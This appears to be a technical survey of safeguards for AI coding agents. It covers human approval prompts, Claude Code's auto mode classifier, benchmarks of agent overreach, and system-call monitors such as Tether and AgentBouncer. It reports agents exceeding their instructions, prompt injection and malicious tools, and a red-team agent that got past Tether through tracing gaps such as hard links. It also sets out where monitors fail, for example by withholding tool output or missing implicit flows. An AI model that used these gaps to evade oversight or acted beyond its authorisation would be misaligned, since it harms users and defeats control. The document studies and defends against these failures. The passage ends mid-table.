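Claude Code's Manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too.

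In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

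The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. That could explain part of the low overall figure, but not the decline during a session, since the stakes stayed the same. However, the testers who went through the most prompts may have been the least careful, which could contribute to the decline.

Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September. Sixty-four percent said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools.

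Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, which was not significantly different from the 67% among the rest. Respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, compared with 43% of the others). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar command, and a survey can't establish causes. But the results give little reason to expect that warning people about the risks would make them read prompts more closely.

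Many users also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had an allow rule for an interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything, according to Anthropic. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

Letting people decide in advance can reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group had to approve each action, another had a model review the actions, and a third set its own rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

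People who wrote their own rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than people who approved each action (by about 20 percentage points) or the model (by about 14). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. In this group, 148 excessive actions went ahead, 133 of them because the person approved them when asked. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but Yan found no reliable saving in total time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

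### What a prompt lets a person judge

Tiredness is only part of the problem, because a prompt may not contain the information that a careful person needs. For the log task, the harness could describe the deletion in several ways:

| Prompt | What a person can judge from it |
|---|---|
| "Clean up old logs?" | Whether the goal is right, but not which files will go |
| "Run find /srv/build/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete?" | The folder and the age limit, for someone who knows the program find |
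| "Delete build-0917.log?", and so on for 212 files | Every name, including those of audit records, for someone who is still reading |
| "Delete 212 files, 3 of them called audit?" | Whether audit records belong in this job |

The last prompt is short and informative, but to produce it the harness has to list the files before deleting them and identify the three unusual names. Listing them is easy here, because find without "-delete" prints the matching names. But the harness can't produce such a preview for every program, and the folder could change between the preview and the deletion.

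Most approval prompts show the command the agent wants to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative prompts in 31 of them. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" means approving whatever code the script contains, even though the command looks routine. In 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

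Some evidence suggests that people judge better when what they review is closer to their own task. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The comparison is loose, since a user may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of code changes) were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for future studies, that a diff gives people something concrete to check and that agents should preview the effects of other actions in the same way.

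### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. OpenAI had released a similar feature for Codex in April, in which a separate agent decides on actions that would cross the sandbox boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

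Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which auto mode handles an action:

1. Claude Code applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, apart from broad allow rules for programs such as Python, which it ignores in this mode.
2. It approves read-only actions and changes to files in the working folder, apart from some protected files such as its own settings.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, which is normally the model Claude Sonnet 5.

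The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls other than read-only ones. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code withholds the explanations because the classifier should judge the agent's actions rather than its justifications, and an agent might argue persuasively that the user had implicitly approved an action. Claude Code withholds tool output to make the classifier harder to manipulate, since that output could contain instructions planted by an outsider.

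Anthropic also tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier received the agent's messages and the tool output as well, it became worse at catching actions that went beyond the request. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it received only tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

Because output is withheld from the classifier, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since made a few exceptions to withholding output. For instance, before a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

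The classifier's rules are written as ordinary sentences, and Anthropic advises administrators to describe their trusted servers and sensitive data as they would to a new engineer. Some rules are absolute, including the one against sending private data to outsiders, but users can override others by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

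When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a notice and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a session that runs without a user, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with other work.

### Why a second stage adds misses

The classifier works in two stages. The first is instructed to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict without reasoning. If the verdict is to allow the action, it goes ahead. If the verdict is to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before making the final decision.

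Anthropic published results for both stages in March 2026. A *false alarm* here is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a *miss* is a dangerous action that it allows. The harmless actions were 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. The dangerous ones were 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, data leaks |
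|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can't catch anything the first stage allowed. It can only release flagged actions, and some of those are dangerous. If the first stage misses a share m of the dangerous actions, and the second releases a share r of the ones it reviews, then:

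```
total misses = m + (1 - m) × r
```

The first stage lets through 6.6% of the overeager actions, and the two stages together let through 17%. The second stage therefore releases about 11% of the dangerous actions that reach it, compared with about 95% of the false alarms.

The value of this tradeoff depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 81 needless refusals and adds about 0.1 misses over 1,000 calls. That is worthwhile unless a miss does more harm than about 780 needless refusals, as deleting a live database easily could. But with the first stage alone, a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after roughly 235 harmless calls, and the user would have to answer prompts again.

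The 17% figure is also imprecise. It corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force push (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of code changes).

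### The same commands before people and the classifier

In the August experiment, Anthropic also gave auto mode the dangerous commands from the 1,053 sessions, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both missed the remaining 110. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat regardless of how long the session had lasted.

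Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, which probably favors a classifier with a list of known dangers. But the gap is far too large for these factors to account for all of it. Data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm.

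Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol under Codex's Auto-review. These results are weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode or any other safeguard.

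### Requests that don't state their limits

Both people and models have trouble when the request itself is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 128 such requests, for example to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of ticket numbers. For each request, the benchmark specifies which jobs, services, files or branches the agent may change. The forbidden ones are deliberately similar to the permitted ones, such as a colleague's job with a neighbouring number.

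Auto mode missed 81% of the forbidden actions in this test. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing this with Anthropic's 17%, which came from everyday work rather than a stress test. One cause was that auto mode approves edits to files in the working folder without consulting the classifier, and these edits made up over a third of all the changes. For example, when the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent edited the file that listed them. Anthropic exempts such edits because developers can review and undo them later, but that reasoning doesn't apply to a file that controls a running system. The classifier also missed 70% of the forbidden actions that did reach it, and blocked 32% of the permitted ones.

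In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code for *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026). The three judges missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the forbidden actions, respectively. But 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A judge can't enforce an unstated rule about whose files the agent may delete.

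The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated the limits, such as the permitted owner and environment, and had each product judge the same actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

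Both kinds of error fell, as the cost formula predicts when a description includes the detail that separates good actions from bad ones. Using a stronger model as the judge did not have this effect. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

The added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits themselves. A limit can also disappear later. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode treats the message as a reason to block deployment, but it rereads the conversation each time instead of storing a rule. In a long session, Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space and may drop that message.

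### Scripts and descriptions that the judge has to trust

Even a clear request doesn't help if the judge lacks information about the action. In the log task, the classifier would receive "Delete the build logs older than 30 days" and a find command that closely matches it. If the agent had listed the folder first, the output would contain audit-2026-08.log, but the classifier wouldn't see it because Claude Code withholds tool output. The two Danas are an easier case because the classifier has grounds to treat dana@example.net as an outsider if an administrator has named example.com as the company's domain.

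Yang and colleagues compared judges with and without access to tool output. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in the result of an earlier query. They tested one checking procedure with nine models. When the limits were stated, the judges missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the output and 4% with it. The study did not test attacks that plant text in the output, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold it.

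Scripts cause a similar problem. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the script's text appears in an earlier tool call, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script does. If the script was already in the project, the classifier may have only its name, and the same is true of a package from the internet. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, doubts that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run.

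Anthropic deals with some of these cases by blocking what the classifier can't resolve. Auto mode blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the folder's name is in a variable whose value came only from earlier output. The agent can try again with the name written out. By default, auto mode also blocks deletions by age or wildcard in shared temporary folders, but the company's log folder isn't a shared temporary folder.

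A command that matches a narrow allow rule can skip the classifier, even if it has an argument that the rule's author didn't foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends nearly all allow rules for shell commands and sends those commands to the classifier, which delays each one.

Tools from other companies may also be described inaccurately. The model in Yan's permission system sorted tools by their names, descriptions and lists of arguments, which the tool's provider writes and no central authority checks. On 100 unfamiliar tools, chosen partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes, the model agreed with human reviewers about the main action 90% of the time. The reviewers used the same descriptions, so this tests how well the model understood them, not whether they were true. A person who approves a call by the tool's name also relies on the provider to have named it accurately.

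### A judge without a specification

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a model used as a reference monitor is "unpredictably probabilistic". A conventional monitor applies fixed rules, or at least has a chance of failure that a cryptographic argument can bound. A model has no specification of which actions to allow after which histories, so nobody can prove that it applies the intended policy. An attacker can also search for inputs that the model misjudges.

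The measurements support the claim that model judges are unpredictable. Yang and colleagues tested Claude Code's classifier three times on the same 24 forbidden actions under the original requests, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. Codex's judge rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk but approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible. A fixed rule could require authorisation regardless of risk.

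Improving a model is also less reliable than tightening a rule. If an administrator removes a permission from a fixed policy, everything the policy blocked before stays blocked. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened version caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

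The main reply is that some rules have no formal statement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that the meaning of "sensitive" and "harmful" depends on context and lies beyond formal policy languages. The translation into formal rules that the paper calls for is still a research problem, so a person or a model has to judge the cases that formal rules don't settle. A human approver has no specification either, and after 50 approval prompts may refuse only one dangerous command in 20.

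The evidence favours a model judge over routine approval prompts. Willison agrees, though he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection. No study here tested whether a model is better than a careful expert who reviews a few important actions. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes systems.

A model is also not enough to prevent something that must never happen. In the August experiment, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Three blocks in a row can bring the user back in, but if an agent tried three such commands and each had an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 30% of the time. An attacker who can choose the commands might succeed more often. For these cases Anthropic recommends deny rules, which take effect before the classifier and which it can't override. A deny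 rule on shell text has the same gaps as any denylist, so the company in the log task would do better to have the sandbox refuse writes to the audit records, whatever the classifier decides.

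## Inferring what a command did from its system calls

A sandbox rule protects the audit records only while they stay in the files it names. Suppose a script copies them into notes.txt and a later command uploads that file. The kernel handles every call involved, but a rule about audit-*.log doesn't cover notes.txt. *Tether*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out from the system calls what the command did, and only then applies the policy.

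### From system calls to eleven actions

The disposable copy builds on a tool called Try, described in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Try puts an empty, writable layer over the real folders instead of duplicating the disk. A program reads the real files, but everything it writes goes into the layer. When the program deletes a file, the layer gains a marker that hides the file. At the end, Try either applies the changes to the real file system or discards the layer.

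In the log task, running find under Try would produce a list of 212 deletions, with the audit records among them, before any of the files had gone. On five scripts written by ChatGPT, Try took between 1.1 and 1.9 times as long as running the script directly. Lamprou and colleagues designed it for mistakes and accidents, though, and exclude programs that deliberately try to get around it. Tether assumes a hostile agent, so a lot depends on what it adds:

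1. Tether runs the command in the disposable layer and records its system calls with strace.
2. A proxy holds each network request the command makes. Tether translates the calls so far into actions, checks them against the policy, and forwards or drops the request.
3. When the command ends, Tether translates and checks the rest.
4. If the policy permits every action, Tether applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them all.

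Network requests need their own check because data can't be taken back once a server has received it. If Tether forwards a request and later refuses something else in the same command, it can discard the file changes but not undo the request.

For the translation, Tether keeps a list of the files each process has read, and passes the list on when data moves to another process through a pipe. The list determines which of eleven actions a call amounts to:

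| Action | When Tether infers it |
|---|---|
| read | A file's contents or details reach the command's output, which the agent reads |
| recvNet | A server's reply reaches the output |
| write | A process that has read no files changes a file |
| copy | A process that has read one file writes to another |
| concatenate | A process that has read several files writes to another, or a process adds to an existing file |
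| create | A new file or folder appears |
| delete | A file or folder disappears |
| downloadNet | A server's reply goes straight into a file |
| uploadNet | A process that has read local files sends something to a server |
| sendNet | A process that has read no local files sends something to a server |
| escalatePrivilege | A program gains administrator rights, for example through sudo |

Inferring the action from system calls removes many aliases. The program cp, a chain of cat commands and a Python script can all copy a file using quite different system calls, and Tether's policy has one name for the result. The kernel already has one name for deletion, but it has no single call that means "copy".

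For the log task, a rule against deleting files named audit-* would apply whether the deletion came from find, rm or a script. Because Tether discards the whole layer, a refusal would also leave the build logs in place, so the job wouldn't be left half finished. For the email, Tether infers an action for both the network address and the host name, so a false name can't hide where the data goes. But none of the eleven actions includes a recipient, so Tether can't tell the two Danas apart.

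### The same command with two verdicts

*Tether* illustrates the policy with three commands. data/servers.csv contains a company's server inventory, which must not leave the company. The agent may read this file and may upload harmless status reports to GitHub. The agent first uploads scratch/report.txt, then copies the inventory over that file, then uploads it again. The first and third commands are identical, so a check on the text of a single command cannot permit the first and refuse the third.

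Tether can, because it keeps a record of what has happened. The record has three parts:

- The *context taint*, T, is the label of the information the agent has taken in so far.
- The *privilege*, P, is either User or Admin.
- The *sensitivity map*, σ, gives a label for every file and server.

The confidentiality labels, from least to most restrictive, are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. The method for combining them comes from Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Any two labels have a *join*, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The join of Public and Sensitive is Sensitive. Denning requires the result of a computation to have a label at least as restrictive as the join of its inputs' labels. Otherwise a program could declassify a secret by adding zero to it. Tether has a second scale, from Trusted to Untrusted,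 that works the same way.

After each permitted action, Tether updates the record. These are the rules for four of the actions:

```
read(r):             T     becomes   T ⊔ σ(r)
write(r):            σ(r)  becomes   σ(r) ⊔ T
copy(s, d):          σ(d)  becomes   σ(s) ⊔ loc(d)
uploadNet(s, h):     no change
```

Here loc(d) is a label for the folder that contains d, and in this example the label is Public. An upload changes nothing on the machine, so the record stays the same, but the policy check before the upload uses the record. In simplified form, the policy permits uploadNet(s, h) only if σ(s) is Public.

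| Command | Action | Label of report.txt before | Verdict | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First upload | uploadNet(report.txt, GitHub) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy | copy(servers.csv, report.txt) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Second upload | uploadNet(report.txt, GitHub) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

A copy replaces the old label because it replaces the old contents. If the agent next copied a public template over the report, the file would be Public again and the agent could upload it. Appending a line to the report would not make it Public, because Tether then counts the file's earlier contents as a source.

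The copy also doesn't change T, because the inventory went from one file to another without the agent reading it. Printing the inventory would have raised T to Sensitive. The full policy combines T with the file's label before an upload, so it would then block the agent from sending even a public file to GitHub, in case the agent had added something it remembered.

If the agent passes the inventory through several temporary files, each copy carries the label along and the same rule still works. This is harder for a policy that keeps only a log of past events. *Tether* compares its approach with Dogwood, an Amazon policy language in which a rule can refer to earlier events but files have no labels. Such a rule has to spell out each step from the inventory to the upload. With m kinds of action that can copy a file, covering every chain of up to k copies takes this many patterns:

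```
m + m² + ... + mᵏ
```

Covering three kinds of action and up to four copies takes 120 patterns, and a chain with a fifth copy matches none of them. A broad rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. It would catch chains of every length but also block a status report copied from a public template. Labels on individual files distinguish the status report from files that contain inventory data.

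### Copies that may not have happened

A trace can show that a process read a.txt and then wrote b.txt. It doesn't record what the process did in memory in between, so it can't show whether any data from a.txt ended up in b.txt. No method can determine this for every program. Tether therefore treats b.txt as if it contains data from a.txt and gives it the label of a.txt. This is called *over-approximation*. The monitor counts every data flow that could have occurred, which causes some false alarms but avoids missing real flows.

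The number of assumed flows can grow quickly. *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs*, a survey of tools that reconstruct attacks from system records, notes that a process with m inputs and n outputs may have up to m × n flows between them. A process that reads 50 files and writes 20 could therefore have 1,000 assumed flows, most of which never happened. *HADES* (2024), a system for detecting attacks on company networks, calls this *dependency explosion*. It is worst in long-running programs, because every input counts as a cause of everything the program does afterwards.

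For coding agents, the typical cause is grep, which searches files for a piece of text. If an agent runs "grep -r" across the whole disk to find a function name, grep reads every file, including those with passwords. Even if grep prints only three lines from the project, Tether treats its output as derived from every file it has read. Tether therefore treats the agent as having read secrets and blocks what it tries to do next. It represents a search that prints a password and one that reads the password without printing it as the same action.

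*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) presents Argus, which uses an even coarser description and marks whole processes as tainted. Once a command has read a sensitive file and returned output, the agent and every command it starts are tainted for the rest of the session. They may then send data only to destinations that Argus derived from the user's intent.

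Flowsh, a shell that Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, developed mainly at Microsoft, gives each shell command a single label:

```
label of command  =  label of the agent's context
                     ⊔ labels of all files the command opened
                     ⊔ labels of all servers it contacted
```

Everything the command outputs or writes receives this label. If one command line copies a public template to status.txt and then searches a secret file, Flowsh labels status.txt as secret, even though the copy came first. Tether tracks the two programs separately, so status.txt stays public. Flowsh also counts a file as read as soon as a program opens it for reading, and overwriting a file never lowers its label.

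The coarser method has an advantage because it only needs to establish which files a command opened, not how data moved among its processes. Flowsh identifies each file inside the kernel when a program opens it, which avoids Watson's race over file names. It also seems precise enough to be useful. On 17 office-type tasks, Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, although the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower.

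Over-approximation misses some information flows. Denning gives the example of a program that sets b to 0 if a is 0 and otherwise does nothing. If b was not 0 beforehand, anyone who reads b afterwards can tell whether a was 0, even if the program never wrote to b. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*. A trace records only the calls a program made, so it can't show a write that didn't happen. Tether acknowledges that it can't guarantee control of such flows, because it is subject to Schneider's limit on monitors that watch a single run.

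### Tether and auto mode on the same runs

Tether's developers tested it on recordings of agents from two benchmarks. In some runs the agent does only a main task, which is an ordinary computing job, and in others it also pursues a harmful side task. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, with 88 main tasks and four side tasks. LinuxArena has ten simulated production systems, more than 340 main tasks and 81 side tasks. The developers rebuilt the environments and replayed each recording inside Tether, one command at a time. They also gave the recordings to an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, once with its standard rules and once with Tether's full policy added.

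| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

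Across both benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Auto mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs with a false alarm rate of 9.7%. With the policy, those rates were 89.2% and 3.5%. These figures are for whole runs, which can contain many commands, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's figures for single tool calls.

Auto mode's false alarms came mostly from blocking file edits that the task explicitly allowed. Adding the policy corrected many of these, but the model then applied the list of permitted servers inconsistently and let some forbidden requests through. Neither version detected attacks hidden inside scripts, where running the command first should help most.

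Nearly all of Tether's lead in the totals comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two of 145 harmful runs and stopped about a third as many harmless runs as Tether did. A team that could tolerate a few misses might reasonably prefer auto mode with the policy there.

Tether's 74 false alarms had three causes:

- In 50 runs, the agent edited a protected file such as /etc/passwd, which lists a computer's users, although the task hadn't asked for this. Some of these edits were part of installing a package.
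- In 17 runs, it had read sensitive or secret files, for example through a broad grep.
- In seven runs, it contacted a server that the task description didn't mention.

Only the second group results from over-approximation. In the other 57 runs, Tether recognised the action correctly and applied the rule as written. The developers argue that this was correct and that a later version could ask the user instead, but a user whose package installation fails will still see it as a false alarm.

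Even a 4.7% rate matters if attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were harmful, Tether would stop about 46 harmless runs for each harmful one, and a user reviewing the refusals might soon get used to overriding them.

### Runs that the test left out

The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether could model. The developers excluded recordings that they couldn't replay to the end or that used outside services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept only the runs in which every action took place in the foreground and was of a type that Tether supports.

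The rest included attacks that no rule about files and servers can identify. For example, an agent that puts harmful code into a file it is supposed to edit performs the same actions as one that does the job properly. *Tether* reports that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena needed a model to inspect the contents. The comparison with auto mode leaves out these runs, in which a model judge might notice something that Tether can't.

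Other runs used databases or started background processes, which Tether doesn't yet track. A stricter policy that blocks both would intercept another 36.3% of runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. But it would block database queries whether they were attacks or part of the job, which is a serious drawback on simulated production systems whose ordinary work involves databases.

Both error rates could be higher on new tasks, because the developers refined the policy using recordings from the benchmarks used to test it. A language model drafted the policy, and the developers tried each draft on recordings and looked for rules to improve until it met their safety goals without blocking too much ordinary work. They did set each task's labels and permitted servers from the description of the main task, without using the side task. The harmful runs are also less varied than one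 might expect from their number, since 199 of the 344 share four side tasks.

Nor can a recording look for another way after a refusal, which live agents such as Gemini CLI sometimes do.

### What the Lean proofs cover

The finished policy has 24 rules and long lists of exceptions, which makes it hard to check by reading. Tether writes it in Lean, the language also used for Agenra's core, and proves seven guarantees about it. One is that secret data never leaves the local network. Another is that an agent that has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data can't gain administrator rights.

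A third guarantee is that secret data never reaches the agent, provided the agent starts without any. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. Only read and recvNet can raise T, and the policy blocks both if the source is Secret. Joining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive, so T stays within that limit after each permitted action, however long the run. The proof must also show that secret data can't end up in a file with a lower label, which depends on copy and concatenate passing labels on.

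A language model wrote the proofs, which is safe because Lean rejects faulty ones. If a policy lacks the desired property, the model can look for a sequence of permitted actions that violates the property. The developers also proved general facts about the policy language. For example, adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's refusal, and a refused action leaves all labels unchanged.

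All these proofs start from a list of abstract actions and don't show that the list matches what the command did. If the translation left out the copy of the inventory, report.txt would still be Public, and the proven policy would follow its rules and permit the second upload. The guarantees therefore depend on Isolate, the component that does the translation, and on the kernel, strace, the proxy and the software that provides the disposable layer.

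Isolate reconstructs from the trace which process started which and which file each descriptor refers to. This is difficult, and Janus got this kind of record wrong for sockets.

Experience with other proven software also suggests that the remaining errors will be in the parts without proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) found that none of CompCert's known bugs were in the proven parts. Most were in the last stage, which prints the finished instructions and has no proof.

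The developers tested Isolate in two ways. First, a program generated random chains of file operations, along with the correct actions and labels for each chain. It carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands and system calls, and compared Tether's labels and verdict with the correct ones. This testing, known as *fuzzing*, can reveal that Isolate misinterprets a method of copying files only if the generator includes that method.

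Second, they told an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past Tether. Five of its ten tasks were to send out a confidential file and five were to change a protected one, with up to 15 rounds per task. The attacks exposed gaps in the tracing. One was that Isolate didn't handle hard links, which give one file several names. The developers fixed the gaps and repeated the test, and over three versions of Tether the attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%.

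Despite the proofs for the policy language, errors in the translation initially let an attacker succeed two times in five, and that figure is as informative as the final one. Each error had a specific cause that the developers could remove, which is an advantage over a model judge. But testing ten tasks with one attacking model can't rule out remaining gaps, and a stronger model might find some.

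The test also used a second model to discard any command that fell outside what Tether can track, and the attacker then had to try something else. In actual use, Tether has to block such commands itself. It already blocks io_uring and shared memory, which its trace would miss, so programs that need either can't run. It decrypts web traffic only for the imitation servers in the tests, and strace slowed the experiments considerably. The developers suggest a decrypting proxy and a faster tracer inside the kernel, but both would add code that the proofs don't cover.

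## Adding task context to low-level checks and delaying the decision

Most of Tether's false alarms came from agents that edited protected files, sometimes while installing a package. Whether such an edit is acceptable depends on the task, and system calls don't include the task. For example, an agent might add a line to ~/.bashrc, a file of commands that run whenever the user opens a shell. If the user asked it to change where the shell looks for programs, editing this file is a normal way to do that. If the user asked it to update a README file, it has no reason to touch ~/.bashrc. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses this example to argue that a check on system calls should also receive the user's request.

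### A model that judges system calls

AgentBouncer pauses the system calls that a tool makes and turns each into a request with an operation, a resource and, for files, a mode:

```
(open,    /dev/null,     write)
(unlink,  /etc/gshadow,  write)
```

It then looks for a decision in four places, in this order:

1. The model's earlier decisions about the same request in this run.
2. A fixed profile, which by default has 60 rules that permit what nearly every task needs, such as running system programs. Users can add rules that refuse requests.
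3. Earlier approvals that the model extended to a whole folder.
4. A language model, called the arbiter.

The arbiter receives the request, the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's stated reason for that call. It judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe requests, however necessary they seem, and allows clearly safe ones. For requests in between, the less necessary a request looks, the more certain the arbiter has to be that it is safe. Claude Code's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier, but AgentBouncer includes them because a single system call reveals little about why a tool is running.

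AgentBouncer blocks direct network connections to the outside and sends that traffic through a proxy. The proxy decrypts web requests so the arbiter can judge the full address and the contents. AgentBouncer permits all connections within the same machine, on the grounds that they can't carry data out. That is true only if no program on the machine will forward data for the agent.

### A tool that also deletes a system file

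In Joos and Pradel's main example, an outsider supplies a tool called validate_patch, described as checking that a patch (a file of proposed code changes) is well formed. The tool does this correctly, but it also deletes /etc/gshadow, which holds password data for user groups. A check on tool calls would receive the same name, arguments and result from a version that only checked the patch.

Under AgentBouncer, the tool starts normally, and the profile permits harmless steps such as writing to /dev/null, which discards output. No rule or earlier decision covers the deletion, so AgentBouncer refers it to the arbiter. The arbiter denies the request because deleting the file would do damage and has nothing to do with checking a patch. Only that system call fails, and the agent gets a note about the denial and finishes its work.

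A sandbox that forbade writes to /etc would also have protected the file, and would not have needed a model. The arbiter is more useful for files like ~/.bashrc, where no fixed rule suits every task.

### Results on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on an agent that was fixing real software problems. They combined 85 harmful goals with four ways of delivering them: an instruction planted in the task description, a malicious tool, a malicious script on the machine, and poisoned code in the project. AgentBouncer reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%. Without an attack, the agent completed 72.94% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without it, which is practically the same. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each task, which otherwise took about a minute and cost about one cent.

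| Defence | What it checks | Successful attacks, malicious tool | Successful attacks, all | Tasks completed without attack |
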